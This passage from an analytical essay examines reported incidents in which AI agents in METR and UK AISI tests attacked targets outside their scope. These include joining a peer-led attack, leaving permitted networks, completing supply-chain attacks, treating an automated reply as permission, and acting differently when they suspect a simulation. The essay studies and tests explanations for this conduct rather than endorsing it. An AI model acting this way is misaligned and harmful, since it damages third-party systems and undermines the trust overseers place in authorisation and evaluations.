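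Trained habit is therefore a serious rival explanation. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If they had learned to accept assignments from their peers, many may have joined without considering whether the attack would help them. METR didn't investigate this possibility, which was outside the agreed scope.

Misread instructions are a weaker explanation. Each agent had clear instructions to use only the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this restriction at length. But they may have mistaken messages from other agents for instructions.

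Recognising a test explains part of the agents' behaviour, because their beliefs about the scorer led them to attack. It doesn't show that they thought the harm was unreal. The agents also didn't all respond in the same way. The LessWrong thread *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* cites one that refused to take part, reasoning that the activity was malicious.

Ward and colleagues' test suggests a way to check METR's account. Researchers could repeat the exercise in a sealed environment and give the agents a full description of the scorer at the start. Agents that wanted only that information would then have no reason to attack anyone for it, while agents that had joined out of a habit of helping might still join an attack if a peer asked.

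METR's evidence has weaknesses too. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. That could have made the attackers' reasons look better organised, or more charitable, than they were.

### Attacks during tests by the UK AI Security Institute

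A smaller incident occurred later the same month. AISI reviewed 122 runs of a cybersecurity test and found 19 cases, in 10 of the runs, where an agent had gone beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the cases, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other two. So presumably Mythos 5 went beyond the scope in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and Sol in one of its 35 (3 per cent). But most of the cases arose from one sustained line of activity, so we shouldn't treat all 19 as independent observations.

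The agents' task was to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. If even one comparable run retrieved the flag without leaving the permitted networks, leaving them wasn't necessary. Leaving could still have been useful to an agent that was stuck.

Misread instructions are a better explanation here than in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. AISI had also connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools. An agent could have assumed that any system on neither list was permitted. That would be a poor reading of the instructions, but it would mean the agent misunderstood what was allowed rather than decided to break a rule.

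Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the safeguards against such behaviour switched off. A supply-chain attack reaches people by compromising software they rely on. Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

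These are rates of *completed* attacks, so they depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. A model that tried in 40 per cent of runs and succeeded in three quarters of its attempts would complete attacks in 30 per cent of runs. A weaker model that tried just as often but succeeded in one attempt in six would complete them in about 7 per cent. The gap in completed attacks alone therefore doesn't show that Astra was more willing to attack than the other two models, though it also carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than they did.

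To decide whether the attack was necessary, we would need to know how often an agent could complete the assigned task while staying within its scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a case in which the model proposed the attack after a summary of earlier failed attempts. Those failures may have made it seem that the permitted methods could not work, but a few failures are weak evidence of that. If each permitted attempt had a 10 per cent chance of working, five in a row would fail 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). An agent that gives up on harmless methods too early will treat a harmful one as necessary when it is merely useful.

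AISI also rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Misreading the instructions is a much less plausible explanation for those attacks, though it may still explain some of the attacks under the original wording.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the other models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An agent that ignored authorisation completely would have no obvious reason to ask. But an agent that wanted permission mainly as an excuse would also ask, and would accept any answer short of a refusal. The next test is to refuse permission. An agent that then stopped would be treating permission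 as a real condition, while one that attacked anyway would have asked only out of habit or for show.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual to make a good impression, or it might do things it would avoid if it thought they could hurt anyone.

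The cost-weigher in the café shows how large the second effect could be. It queues because queuing is worth 90 to it and pushing is worth 85, which is 95 minus an expected disutility of 10. If it were 90 per cent confident that the other customers were simulated and didn't matter, the expected disutility would fall to 1. Pushing would then be worth 94, so it would push. It would behave exactly like a maximiser, although its concern for real people hadn't changed.

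A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also be false and dangerous. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models, during cybersecurity evaluations, gained access to systems they weren't supposed to touch. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believed the instructions would have seen no real harm in its actions. A tester could distinguish that belief from indifference to harm by keeping the task and the available routes the same and varying only how real the surroundings appear.
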